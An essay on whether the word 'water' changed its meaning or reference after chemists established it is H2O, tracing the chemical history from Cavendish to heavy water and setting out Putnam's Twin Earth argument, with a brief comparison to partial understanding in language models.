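# Water and H2O: how a scientific discovery changes what a word means, and what this shows about partial understanding in AI

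## Four questions about the word "water"

People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew what it consists of. In the 1780s chemists worked out that it is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and during the nineteenth century they settled on the formula H2O. Speakers often learn a surprising fact about a thing they already have a word for and keep using the word. Philosophers of language have argued about water since the 1970s because it is a familiar example of this. Speakers know more after such a discovery, but philosophers disagree about whether anything else changes, in particular whether the word still means what it did.

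A speaker of English in 1750 and another today both look at a puddle and say "water is wet". The speaker of 1750 may have believed, as ancient philosophers did, that water is an element. By 1797 the Encyclopaedia Britannica carried an account of the "late celebrated discovery of the composition of water", and the speaker today probably learned the formula at school. Both sentences seem to be true, but do the two people say the same thing? They do in one respect, since both call the puddle wet. But "what a person says" can refer to several properties of a sentence, and the two speakers may agree in some and differ in others, so we need terms to tell these properties apart.

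### What "water" stands for

The word "water" has a spelling, a pronunciation and a history, and hundreds of millions of people share it. A concept is what a thinker uses to think about a thing or kind. Someone who wakes up thirsty and reaches for the tap is using a concept of water whether or not the word crosses her mind, and a French speaker, whose word is "eau", may well have the same concept. A word expresses a concept, but the two can correspond only loosely. In *Meanings, Concepts, and Natural Kinds*, a set of lecture slides, the philosopher and linguist Paul Pietroski suggests that a typical word connects to a family of concepts, which people use to think about things in different ways. A plumber and a chemist talking about water would then be using different concepts from that family.

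Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind in the world that it stands for. "Venus" refers to a planet, and "water" refers to a substance. Pietroski objects that only people, not words, refer to things. Even if much of his objection is right, we can still talk about what a word refers to, as shorthand for what speakers use it to refer to.

The extension of a word is everything it correctly applies to. For "water", that means every sample of water, including the puddle, the contents of the kettle and Lake Michigan. Reference and extension are easy to confuse here because "water" is used in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* separates the singular term "water", which names a substance, from the predicate "is water", which is true of particular bits of stuff. The philosopher Scott Soames, in *Is H20 a Liquid*, compares "water" to "red", which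 names a color in "red is a color" and describes a shirt in "Bill's shirt is red". Likewise, "water is a compound" is about the substance, and "the liquid in the glass is water" is about what is in the glass. If "water" came to name a different substance, it would normally apply to different samples, so for most purposes reference and extension change together.

Hilary Putnam (1975) points out in *The meaning of 'meaning'* that it is an idealisation to speak of "the" extension of a word. A mathematical set either contains a given object or doesn't, but ordinary words have borderline cases, and the line between the clear cases and the borderline ones is itself blurred. Putnam's example is "tree", but the same is true of "water". Tap water contains minerals, and if one keeps stirring mud into a bucket of water, the contents eventually stop being dirty water and become wet mud.

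Even "water is wet" is complicated, because ice and water vapour are both H2O and neither is wet. One response is that "water" has a narrow sense, which covers only the liquid, and a broad sense, which covers the substance in all its states. In *Water and Ice*, Adam Sennet doubts that such sentences require us to read "water" as restricted to the liquid. He observes that "water is refreshing" is also true, and that very hot water does not make it false. This doesn't show that "water" has a further sense covering only refreshing water, since general sentences of this sort can be true despite exceptions. The disagreement matters little for the two speakers at the puddle, who are looking at liquid water, but a claim that the extension of "water" has changed should not depend on switching between "the liquid" and "the substance".

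"Water" is also the textbook example of a natural kind term. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, explained natural kinds as classes of things "that we regard as of explanatory importance", whose usual distinguishing features are held together or explained by some underlying mechanism. Gold and tigers are natural kinds, but the things in my desk drawer are not, since nothing deeper explains why they belong together. To call "water" a natural kind term is to say that it stands for such a class, so that the stuff in lakes and the stuff in rain resemble each other for a reason science can find. But the kind that ordinary speakers pick out with "water" might not be the chemist's kind, and *Water is not H2O* criticizes philosophers for often assuming that ordinary and scientific kinds coincide.

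### What else a word's meaning might include

Two expressions can refer to the same thing and differ in meaning, so asking whether "water" changed its meaning is not the same as asking whether it came to refer to something else. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument for this. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, though people once thought they were two heavenly bodies, one visible before sunrise and the other after sunset. A person could understand both expressions perfectly well, and be certain that the morning star is the morning star, while doubting or denying that the morning star is the evening star. If the two expressions had the same meaning, that person would have nothing to find out.

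The same reasoning applies to "water" and "H2O". A pupil who knows that water is water learns something when the teacher says that water is H2O.

Extension can't substitute for meaning either. Putnam repeats a standard example, the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one organ has the other, the two phrases are true of exactly the same creatures, but they obviously differ in meaning.

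What, then, does meaning include besides reference? Two candidates matter for the case of water, and they differ in size.

The smaller is what Putnam called a stereotype, the typical features that a community expects anyone who uses a word to know. For "water" Putnam lists colorless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching, "etc." Paul Needham complains about that "etc." in *What is water?* (2000), because once one tries to fill out the list, it is hard to say where the layman's conception is supposed to stop. The features need not be true of every sample. Water in the Mississippi is not transparent, and seawater is not tasteless. On Putnam's account, the stereotype sets a minimum for taking part in the conversation. Someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger", and there isn't much point in talking about tigers with him. Putnam allows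 for people in between. An English speaker who knows that tigers are large cats, but not that they have stripes, knows part of the meaning.

The larger candidate is conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and associations that links a concept to other concepts and, on broader versions of the idea, to perception and action. The concept of water is linked to thirst, rain, rivers, washing, drowning, ice and steam. Anyone who has it can work out that tipping over a glass of water will wet the table and that a pan left on the stove will boil dry. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, illustrate the idea with a postage stamp. People use the concept in connection with payment, letters and delivery. The look and material of actual stamps seem to matter very little to it, since we can imagine stamps made of clear glass or larger than a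 house. When credit cards changed the concept of payment, the concept of a stamp changed slightly too, and people knew right away that they could buy stamps with a card.

A stereotype is a short list that everyone is supposed to have. A conceptual role includes everything a particular thinker connects with water, so it differs between a sailor and a plumber, and between the same child at four and at fourteen. A discovery can therefore change a conceptual role much more easily than it can change a stereotype.

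### One claim, four questions

Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, discuss water in an argument about language models, AI systems that learn to predict text. They write that when people discovered the composition of water, those people "grew their conceptual network and even revised their reference for the term". In Piantadosi and Hill's view, the concept already had some meaning before the discovery, and the word had long played a conceptual role. They think language models have a partial understanding in much the same way.

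The passage is short and sounds like common sense, but it contains answers to four separate questions. A reader could accept some of the answers and reject others.

Did the reference change? Piantadosi and Hill say that people revised it. Putnam holds that the extension of "water" on Earth was "just as much H2O" in 1750 as in 1950, and that what changed was people's ability to tell when something else had been passing for water. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Putnam must reject the claim if "revised their reference" means that the word came to stand for different stuff, but he could accept it if it means that people gained a new way of picking out the same stuff, by testing its composition. Piantadosi and Hill don't say which they mean, though they remark elsewhere that people who don't know the formula could not pick out water by its chemistry, which fits the second reading.

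Whichever it is, an answer about reference does not settle the question about meaning. The word "I" refers to Anna when Anna uses it and to Ben when Ben does, but its meaning stays the same. Putnam discusses "I" for this reason, but he denies that "water" works the same way. He counts extension as part of what "water" means, so on his view any change in its extension is also a change in its meaning.

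Did the meaning change? Conversely, a word can gain a new meaning and keep its old reference. Putnam's example is "straight line". In Euclid's geometry, exactly one parallel to a given line runs through any point not on that line. Suppose this principle were part of the stereotype of straightness, so that a person who did not know it would not count as having learned the word (Putnam thinks this somewhat unlikely). Physicists then discover that space is not Euclidean. Speakers have to give up the stereotype, which is part of the meaning of "straight line", but the phrase still applies to the same lines.

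Something like this could have happened to "water". Putnam denies that its meaning changed for the average speaker between 1750 and 1850, which is plausible because few people then knew any chemistry. Today the formula "H2O" is widely known. Putnam grants that a liquid's composition might possibly count as the meaning of its name if every adult speaker knew it, so even on his view the meaning of "water" may have shifted well after the discovery, without any change in what the word applies to. On a conceptual role view, the shift comes early, because Lavoisier's concept of water acquired links to "hydrogen" and "oxygen" as soon as he accepted the result. It remains an open question whether such links create a new meaning or only enrich the old one.

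Did "water" have meaning before the discovery? This is the easiest of the four questions, partly because a phrase can have meaning without a referent. Piantadosi and Hill include "perpetual motion machine" in a list of terms with no possible referent. Inventors understood the phrase well enough to spend years trying to build one, and physicists understood it well enough to show that nobody could. The phrase never had a referent that could change, yet it had meaning both before and after the physicists' result. So "water" could certainly have meaning in 1750, when people knew its referent from daily life and only its composition was unknown. Hardly anyone in the debate denies this. People disagree about what that early meaning consisted of and whether it already extended to H2O.

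Does the answer carry over to a machine that knows only part of what we know? Piantadosi and Hill think it does. A yes to the question about 1750 is not enough to support their reasoning, because there are different kinds of partial understanding. Someone who partially understands a word has some but not all of a fully competent user's knowledge and abilities, and the kind depends on which part is missing. The speaker of 1750 lacked the chemistry but had drunk water and washed in it all his life. A language model trained only on text has plenty of chemistry and many sentences about thirst and rain, but it has never had contact with water. If the early meaning of "water" lay in the links between concepts, the model has a good share of it, but if it lay in the speaker's contact with water, the comparison with 1750 supports the model's case much less. Many current models also learn from images,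 which give them some record of what water looks like, though not of what it is like to drink.

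## How chemists came to hold that water is H2O

Aristotle, like the speaker of 1750, took water for an element, one of four with earth, air and fire. Newton, Voltaire and Hume did not know that it was H2O, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang points out in *Water* (2012). After the 1780s, chemists took about eighty more years to agree on the formula. Along the way they connected water to two gases, to electricity and to counts of atoms, and later to ions and isotopes. Competent people resisted several of these connections, often with good arguments.

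### Water as an element

Aristotle used "element" in a different sense from modern chemists. In his physics, water was the cold and wet element, and heat could turn it into air, which was hot and wet. José Luis Granados Mateo explains in *Is water H₂O? (1)* that water counted as simple because of its place in this scheme of qualities and changes.

Christopher Grisdale (2010), in *Conceptual Change*, suggests that the early Greeks had no single concept of water. Hesiod's poems have one deity for fresh water, Tethys, and another for the ocean, Oceanus, and Grisdale infers that fresh water and ocean water were separate concepts, which Thales and later philosophers merged. Separate gods are weak evidence for separate concepts, and the *Odyssey* uses the ordinary Greek word for water when Hermes complains about having to cross so much "salt water".

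To think of water as a compound, chemists also needed the right idea of a compound. In the Aristotelian tradition, the ingredients of a natural substance merged into something that was the same in every part. Ursula Klein (2015), in *A Revolution that never happened*, traces a different idea, that the ingredients survive inside the compound, to the work of apothecaries and metallurgists, who could combine an acid with a metal to make a salt and then get the metal back. In 1718 the French apothecary Étienne François Geoffroy used this idea in a table showing which substances combine with which. Salts and alloys fitted the idea well, but nobody had yet knowingly put water together or taken it apart.

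### One experiment, two readings

The chemists who first made water from gases mostly believed in phlogiston. On this theory, anything that burns contains phlogiston and loses it as it burns. A metal also loses phlogiston when it turns into a calx, the crumbly substance we call rust or oxide. Charcoal is rich in phlogiston, so heating a calx with charcoal turns it back into metal.

Henry Cavendish had collected hydrogen, then called "inflammable air", by dropping metals into acid. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and got oxygen, a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he reasoned that air without phlogiston would absorb it especially readily.

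In 1781 Cavendish exploded the two gases together and found dew on the glass. The stated aim of his *Experiments on Air*, which he presented to the Royal Society in January 1784, was to find out why ordinary air shrinks when things burn in it, not what water consists of. He concluded that nearly all the inflammable air and about a fifth of the common air had turned into water. He recognised the water by familiar tests. It had no taste or smell, and it left no residue when it evaporated.

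The news reached Antoine Lavoisier in Paris in June 1783, according to the Victorian historian William Whewell. Lavoisier was already attempting something similar, and Gaspard Monge did the same experiment at about the same time. Everyone could see the water, but they disagreed about where it came from:

- Lavoisier: hydrogen + oxygen → water
- Cavendish, and later Priestley: phlogisticated water + dephlogisticated water → water

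Cavendish took inflammable air to be water with too much phlogiston, and dephlogisticated air to be water with too little. When the two gases combine, the excess phlogiston in one makes up the deficit in the other, and water condenses out. On this view, both gases already contained water, and water was still an element. The idea was plausible at the time. Everyone knew that liquids give off vapours, so it was natural to suppose that other "airs" contained water too, and Lavoisier thought that water and other liquids became gases by taking up heat.

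But people could believe in phlogiston without treating water as an element. James Watt, the steam engineer, proposed that water consists of dephlogisticated air and phlogiston that have lost some of their heat. Richard Kirwan, who identified inflammable air with phlogiston, also thought that it combines with dephlogisticated air to form water. Whether water is a compound and whether phlogiston exists were therefore separate questions, though people often argued about them together.

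Lavoisier's strategy was to weigh everything. In 1785 he made and decomposed water in a large public demonstration. To decompose it, he passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings. Inflammable air came out at the far end and the iron got heavier, so he concluded that the iron had taken the oxygen out of the steam. Martin Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, gives Lavoisier's result for one pound of water as 0.86866273 pound of oxygen and 0.13133727 pound of hydrogen. Critics rightly doubted the precision. Those figures give a ratio of oxygen to hydrogen of about 6.6 to 1 by weight, and the modern value is close to 8 to 1.

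Priestley also explained the gun barrel result. He said the iron gives up phlogiston, which comes out as inflammable air, and gains weight because it absorbs water in the phlogiston's place. The weights add up on this account too. Weighing could refute a theory which implied that weight would disappear, as the Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele's did, but it could not show whether the iron had absorbed oxygen or whole water.

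Lavoisier's advantage was that he could explain calxes, water and most of the known acids in the same way, as combinations of oxygen with something else, in proportions that others could check. He was wrong to extend this explanation to all acids. He coined "oxygen" from Greek words for "acid-former", but some acids, including hydrochloric acid, turned out to contain none. Even so, by the end of the 1780s a chemist who followed him had a concept of water that was linked to hydrogen and oxygen, as no earlier concept had been.

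### Two gases, two inches apart

In 1800 Alessandro Volta's pile, the first battery, gave experimenters a steady electric current. William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle soon put wires from a pile into water. Hydrogen bubbled up at one wire. At the other, oxygen at first corroded the metal, but it later bubbled up as a gas when the wires were gold or platinum. The Dutch experimenters Adriaan Paets van Troostwijk and Jan Rudolph Deiman had already decomposed water with electric sparks in 1789, but they got small amounts of the two gases mixed together. Because the pile produced the gases separately, without iron to complicate the interpretation, the experiment looked like the proof that Lavoisier's followers had lacked.

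But the wires were nearly two inches apart, and nobody saw bubbles between them. If the current split a particle of water into hydrogen and oxygen, the two gases should have appeared in the same place. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy posed the problem as a dilemma, which Granados Mateo recounts in *Is Water H₂O? (2)*. If both gases come from one molecule, how did they get so far apart? If they come from two, why does one molecule give up only its hydrogen and the other only its oxygen? The English chemist Humphry Davy called the facts "totally incommensurable with the usually received theory of chemistry".

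Johann Wilhelm Ritter, in Germany, had a neat solution. He proposed that nothing splits at all:

- at the negative wire: water + negative electricity → hydrogen
- at the positive wire: water + positive electricity → oxygen

Each gas forms where it appears, so nothing has to travel. When hydrogen and oxygen explode together, their opposite electricities cancel and leave water. Some chemists had reasons to identify negative electricity with phlogiston, and anyone who did so returned to Cavendish's scheme, in which water is an element.

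Chemists who thought water was a compound had to explain how its parts crossed the gap between the wires. In 1806, Theodor Grotthuss suggested that the water molecules between the wires form a chain and swap partners along it, so that free hydrogen and oxygen appear only at the two ends. He had no independent evidence for the chain. Chang's chapter *Electrolysis* (2012) argues that most chemists dismissed Ritter's view although no one had conclusively refuted it. By then they had built a productive research programme on the idea that water is a compound, and they continued it even though the distance problem remained unsolved for most of the century.

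### HO or H2O

In 1808 John Dalton published a theory that the atoms of each element have a characteristic weight. Chemists who accepted that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen could now ask how many atoms of each its smallest particle contains. Dalton admitted that he could not be certain of the answer.

Chemists could measure that hydrogen and oxygen combine in a ratio of about 1 to 8 by weight (in rounded modern figures, which Dalton did not have). If a particle of water has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom must weigh 16 times as much as each hydrogen atom to keep the ratio at 1 to 8. One can work out the weight from the formula or the formula from the weight, but Dalton knew neither, so he relied on a rule of simplicity. Water was the only compound of hydrogen and oxygen that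 he knew, so he gave it the simplest formula, HO. In 1810 he briefly allowed that H2O was possible.

More weighing could not settle water's formula, because different sets of atomic weights and formulas fit the same measurements. An exercise in Chang's chapter *HO or H2O?* (2012) shows that any consistent set stays consistent if we halve the atomic weight of one element and double the number of its atoms in every formula. If we halve today's atomic weight for oxygen, water becomes H2O2 and carbon dioxide becomes CO4, but every measured combining weight stays the same.

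Chemists used several such sets at the same time. The table gives four of the sets Chang lists, with the weight of hydrogen fixed at 1.

| Who used it | Oxygen | Silver | Water | Silver oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmelin, Liebig and others | 8 | 108 | HO | AgO |
| Berzelius (1826) | 16 | 216 | H2O | AgO |
| Dumas (1828) | 16 | 216 | H2O | AgO |
| Gerhardt | 16 | 108 | H4O2 | Ag2O |

In every row, the mass ratio of hydrogen to oxygen in water is 1 to 8, and that of silver to oxygen in silver oxide is 13.5 to 1.

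Amedeo Avogadro had proposed a solution in 1811, using volumes. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac had found that gases combine in simple ratios by volume, such as two volumes of hydrogen to one of oxygen. Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of any gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of particles. If so, two particles of hydrogen combine with every particle of oxygen, and the formula H2O seems to follow.

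The difficulty was that the reaction yields two volumes of water vapour. If one volume holds a thousand particles, then two thousand particles of hydrogen and one thousand of oxygen produce two thousand particles of water. Each water particle contains oxygen, so every oxygen particle must split in half. But atoms were supposed to be indivisible, so Avogadro concluded that a particle of oxygen gas is a pair of atoms, O2, which separate when water forms.

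Ammonia shows that hydrogen comes in pairs as well, because three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen make two volumes of ammonia, or one and a half hydrogen particles for each particle of ammonia. Water alone does not show this, since each water particle could contain one whole hydrogen particle. With hydrogen as H2 and oxygen as O2, the equation for water balances: 2H2 + O2 → 2H2O. Avogadro's terms made this hard to follow. *Essay on a Manner of Determining the Relative Masses* (1811) calls the particles of a gaseous element "constituent molecules" and its atoms "elementary molecules".

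Most chemists refused. To them it looked as if Avogadro had met a fact that refuted his assumption and had invented double atoms to save it. Why would two atoms of the same element stick together, and if two can, why not three or more? Many chemists also believed that atoms combine because they have opposite electric charges. Two hydrogen atoms, both positive, ought to repel each other. Jean-Baptiste Dumas later tried to apply the method to other vapours and got what looked like four atoms to a particle for phosphorus and six for sulphur, which made the whole approach seem arbitrary. (Phosphorus vapour really is P4.)

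Chemists came to agree on H2O in the 1860s. The credit usually goes to Stanislao Cannizzaro, who in 1858 based a coherent system of atomic weights on Avogadro's ideas. *HO or H2O?* gives him less credit and gives more to organic chemists, who had found a way to count atoms by replacing them.

Alexander Williamson's work on alcohol and ether, from around 1850, supported the view that a particle of water contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Replacing part of the hydrogen in water with an ethyl group, a unit of carbon and hydrogen, gives ordinary alcohol. Replacing the rest in the same way gives ether. Since the hydrogen can be replaced in two steps, a particle of water must have more than one hydrogen atom. Williamson also made an ether with one ethyl and one methyl group, which is hard to explain unless a single oxygen atom is bonded to both groups.

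This kind of counting avoids Dalton's circle because it doesn't require knowing any atomic weights. If water has two hydrogen atoms per oxygen atom, and the measured ratio of hydrogen to oxygen by weight is 1 to 8, then an oxygen atom must weigh 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom. From many such reactions, chemists worked out how many bonds each kind of atom forms, called its valency, which is one for hydrogen, two for oxygen and four for carbon. Chang's emphasis on substitution seems right as an account of how chemists broke the circle, but Cannizzaro's work with gas volumes also mattered, because it led to the same formula by a very different method.

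Even then, chemists who wrote "H2O" did not all mean the same thing by it. August Kekulé, one of the founders of structural chemistry, said that whether atoms exist "has but little significance from a chemical point of view". A chemist could use the formula to record what replaces what in reactions without believing it described a tiny object.

### Ions and heavy water

The distance problem remained until late in the century, when Svante Arrhenius solved it with the theory that some substances split into charged particles, called ions, when they dissolve, even without a battery. When he told his professor, Per Cleve, that he had a new theory, Cleve answered that this was very interesting and said goodbye. Cleve later explained that new theories were so numerous and short-lived that he had expected this one to disappear too.

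Water itself contains a few positive ions, which chemists now write as H3O+, and a few negative ions, OH−. A current drives them in opposite directions, as London South Bank University's page *Water electrolysis* describes. Hydrogen forms at the negative electrode and oxygen at the positive one, from different molecules, which resolves Haüy's dilemma. Grotthuss was partly right, because hydrogen ions move through water by a kind of relay, in which a molecule accepts one ion at one side and passes on another.

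In the early 1930s Harold Urey, Ferdinand Brickwedde and George Murphy found that the "H" in the formula covers more than one kind of atom. They let liquid hydrogen evaporate slowly, examined the light from what was left, and found the faint lines of an atom about twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen. This was deuterium, an isotope of hydrogen, which means it has the same nuclear charge but a different mass. In 1933 Gilbert Newton Lewis produced nearly pure heavy water, D2O, by electrolysis, which removes ordinary hydrogen faster and leaves the deuterium behind.

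Heavy water (D2O) looks like ordinary water, but it is about 11 per cent denser and freezes at 3.8 degrees Celsius, and laboratory animals die if they drink nothing else for long enough. Its hydrogen and oxygen combine in a ratio of 1 to 4 by weight, so the measurement that Dalton started from does not hold for it. Every glass of ordinary water contains some heavy water. Roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400 in ordinary water is deuterium, mostly in mixed molecules, HDO. Oxygen also has three stable isotopes, which makes nine stable varieties of water molecule. Chemistry alone may not settle whether the word "water" had always referred to D2O, or to ice.

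Chemists now describe liquid water as a changing population of molecules. At room temperature, about two molecules in a billion are split into ions at any moment, which still amounts to about fifteen thousand trillion ions of each sort in a glass of pure water. Hydrogen nuclei hop between molecules so often that an oxygen atom typically keeps the same ones for only about a thousandth of a second. Mixing equal amounts of H2O and D2O soon turns about half the molecules into HDO. Neighbouring molecules also attract one another through hydrogen bonds, most of which break and re-form within trillionths of a second. So "H2O" gives the composition of the liquid and of most of its molecules at a given instant, but the molecules are not all identical and do not keep the same atoms for long.

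### Did chemists have to end up here?

Chang thinks that chemists in the 1780s, after 1800 and in the debate over whether water was HO or H2O never had evidence that justified accepting one system and abandoning its rivals. He thinks they gave up phlogiston too soon, and that continuing to work with rival systems would have done science no harm and probably some good.

Historians and philosophers have mostly criticised his account of the 1780s. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, compare the theories topic by topic and find that the evidence overwhelmingly favoured Lavoisier by 1790 or 1791, with 1785 as the turning point. On water, they object that nobody had direct evidence that the gases already contained it. They also point out that phlogiston theorists contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. Priestley, for example, at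 one stage thought dephlogisticated air was about nine-tenths water, and at other times gave quite different accounts of it.

Kusch grants for the sake of argument that the experiments alone did not settle the matter, but replies that chemists also had other good reasons to trust Lavoisier's side, such as its record and its standing with other experts. He cites a count of French authors in which 45 had accepted the core of the new system by 1789, another 24 came out for it in the 1790s, and six held out. Kirwan, who had written a book defending phlogiston, conceded in 1791. The count is evidence that the new chemistry persuaded people, but is not enough by itself to establish that it deserved to. Klein denies that the two sides were deeply divided. Both worked with the same substances and the same idea of a compound, so chemists could switch without much trouble.

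Hricko, in *Scientific Rationality*, takes the middle position that it was rational to drop phlogiston and would also have been rational to keep it. Several prominent phlogiston theorists had identified phlogiston with hydrogen. If they had won the argument over names, we might now say that water is a compound of phlogiston and oxygen, and mean what chemists today mean when they say it is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen.

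Chang seems right that no single experiment of the 1780s ruled out the view that water is an element, since Cavendish and Priestley could account for each one, but his critics also seem right that the results together favoured Lavoisier well before 1800. The choice between HO and H2O stayed open for longer. Dalton's circle is a matter of arithmetic, and until chemists could count atoms independently, they could prefer either formula only by making assumptions that a reasonable person could reject. Joachim Schummer (2013), reviewing Chang's book, finds its division of nineteenth-century atomic chemistry into five systems too neat, but he accepts its main point about competing approaches. He also reads Chang as showing that the answer "yes, water is H2O" is not fully conclusive even now. That is much harder to accept if it is about how many atoms of each element a water molecule has, since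 spectroscopists can now measure the angle between its two hydrogen atoms.

The discovery that water is H2O has no single date. Cavendish made water from two gases in 1781 but did not think it was a compound. Lavoisier thought it was in 1783 but had no formula. Avogadro had the formula in 1811 but convinced almost nobody. When chemists finally agreed on it, some of them doubted that atoms existed. Throughout, they agreed on which liquid they were arguing about. When Lavoisier's colleagues in Paris burned large quantities of the two gases, Watt reported that the product "appeared, by every test, to be pure water". People had used those tests long before anyone thought of hydrogen.

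## The view that "water" always referred to H2O

People once tested water by its taste, smell and residue, none of which revealed its chemical formula. Putnam thinks these people were still talking about H2O, and had been for as long as they had the word. As an externalist, he holds that a word's meaning depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community, not only on what is in the speaker's head.

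In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), a shorter version of his long paper on meaning, Putnam argues that no notion of meaning can satisfy both of two assumptions that most earlier philosophers had made together. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that the meaning of a word determines its extension, so two words with the same meaning must apply to the same things.

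### Two planets in 1750

Putnam supposes that somewhere in the galaxy there is a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours, where people even speak English. The liquid in its rivers and lakes is not H2O but has a long formula that he abbreviates to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell it from water. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the locals call it "water". A crew arriving from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets. After analysing a sample, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

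So far, the difference might come from what chemists on the two planets know. To rule that out, Putnam moves the story back to 1750, before anyone on either planet has the chemistry. Oscar is a typical English speaker on Earth, and he has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same thoughts, the same feelings and the same inner monologue. The argument then runs:

1. Oscar and his counterpart are in the same psychological state.
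2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and not to XYZ, while his counterpart's applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
3. So a speaker's psychological state does not settle what his word applies to.
4. If two words apply to different things, they differ in meaning.
5. So a speaker's psychological state does not settle what his word means.

Or, as Putnam put it, "'meanings' just ain't in the head!"

Putnam more or less stipulates that the two men are in the same psychological state. Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two can't be atom-for-atom copies, but he only needs their mental lives to match. He also uses "psychological state" in a narrow sense, for states that don't require that anything outside the person exists. Being jealous of Ben's regard for Anna is not such a state, because it requires Ben and Anna to exist. Someone who objects that Oscar thinks about water and his counterpart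 thinks about XYZ is using a wider sense of the term, and has already granted Putnam most of what he wants.

The link between extension and meaning is more open to dispute. One could say that "water" has the same meaning on both planets but a different extension on each, much as "I" keeps its meaning but refers to a different person when someone else says it. The philosopher David Lewis preferred something like this view. Putnam rejects it. He says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. If extension were no part of meaning, "elm" and "beech" would be synonyms when he used them, which he finds absurd.

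But the argument depends mainly on the premise that Oscar's word did not apply to XYZ. That premise needs defending, because if someone had handed him a glass of XYZ, he would have called it water and drunk it.

### How a glass of water fixes the reference

Suppose a woman teaches a child the word "water" by pointing to a glass and saying "this liquid is called water". According to Putnam, she assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around her call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, she will withdraw the lesson. If it holds water, the lesson succeeds, and from then on anything counts as water if and only if it is the same liquid as what was in the glass.

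Putnam writes this relation "sameL", for "same liquid", and he defines it like this:

- *x* is sameL as *y* if and only if *x* and *y* are both liquids and they agree in important physical properties.

The important properties of a liquid are normally what it ultimately consists of and how its ingredients combine to produce the features we notice. Putnam writes that the ingredients might be hydrogen and oxygen, "or earth, air, fire, water, or whatever", so his account does not assume modern chemistry.

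Neither the woman nor the child needs to know which properties these are. A detective can ask whether the same person left two sets of footprints without knowing who it was, and the question has a right answer before she finds it. Similarly, Oscar could use "water" for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in the local rivers. What that stuff actually was determined what the word referred to, even if he didn't know what it was. The familiar tests helped him find samples, but they did not define the word. He would have been wrong to call the glass of XYZ water, just as he might have been wrong about some other liquid that looked like water.

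Putnam argues that Archimedes did not use his word for gold merely for things that passed the tests of his day. On a rival view he did, so "gold" meant one thing to him and means another to a modern assayer, and we can't use our meaning to say he was wrong. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that passes every test Archimedes had, though we can now tell that it isn't gold. We could show Archimedes that it separates into two metals when melted, and that his other samples don't. He could see this without knowing any of our theory, and Putnam thinks he would eventually have concluded that the piece might not be gold. If so, Putnam is right about Archimedes's word, but this is a guess about what an ancient Greek would have said. Putnam admits that we cannot be certain ancient words worked like ours, though he is much surer about present-day English.

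The method depends on the samples having something in common. If the lakes had held many different liquids that shared only their look and taste, anything with enough of the familiar features would have been water. Jade is a real intermediate case, since the word applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ chemically but share a characteristic texture. Putnam says that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, we would have had two kinds of water. So whether Oscar's word excluded XYZ depended on what was in Earth's lakes, which Oscar had no way of finding out.

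### What the discovery changed

Putnam proposes describing a word's meaning in a standard form with at least four parts, rather than identifying the meaning with any single object.

| Part | Entry for "water" | What the discovery did to it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical class | mass noun, concrete | nothing |
| Semantic class | natural kind, liquid | nothing |
| Stereotype | colorless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching, etc. | nothing at first, though "H2O" may have joined the list once schools taught it |
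| Extension | H2O, give or take impurities | nothing, but chemists could now describe it |

The grammatical class, the semantic class and the stereotype describe what an ordinary speaker must master. The extension describes what is in the world, so listing "H2O" there does not imply that anyone in 1750 knew water's chemical composition. Any other accurate description of the same stuff would be equally correct, including one that mentions only Lake Michigan. The description of the Twin Earth word would be the same except that "XYZ" would replace "H2O".

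The discovery moved water from the elements to the compounds, but "element" is not among the semantic classes Putnam lists for "water". His classes are broad everyday categories, such as "animal" and "liquid", that are so central to how we sort things that we almost never have to move anything out of them. "Element" would have been part of the stereotype if people in 1750 had required someone to believe that water was an element in order to count as knowing the word, but there is no sign that they did.

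The table leaves out something that did change. Putnam can't tell an elm from a beech, but when he says "elm" the word still applies only to elms, because other members of his community can tell the trees apart and he is willing to rely on them. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. With gold, some people wear the rings, others sell them, and a few know how to test the metal. Putnam thinks philosophers have treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone, and too little like steamships, which need a crew.

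Putnam says that the use of "water" did not depend on experts before the rise of chemistry. In 1750 no one on either planet could have told water from XYZ, so the samples alone determined the extension of Oscar's word. Later, ordinary speakers could ask experts to identify a doubtful liquid. Putnam adds that in this way even a very obscure fact about water can become part of the word's "social meaning", although hardly any speaker knows it. He denies that the extension changed, but his view leaves room for a sense in which the community's meaning grew.

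### Necessary, but learned by experiment

Saul Kripke reached a similar view independently, in lectures he gave in January 1970 and published as *Naming and Necessity*. He began with proper names. People once identified Venus, which they called Hesperus, by its place in the evening sky, but it would have been the same planet even if it had followed a different path. Kripke concluded that a description can fix what a name refers to without being what the name means. He called an expression a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which it refers to anything. "Hesperus" is a rigid designator, but "the brightest planet in the evening sky" is not, because another planet might have been the brightest.

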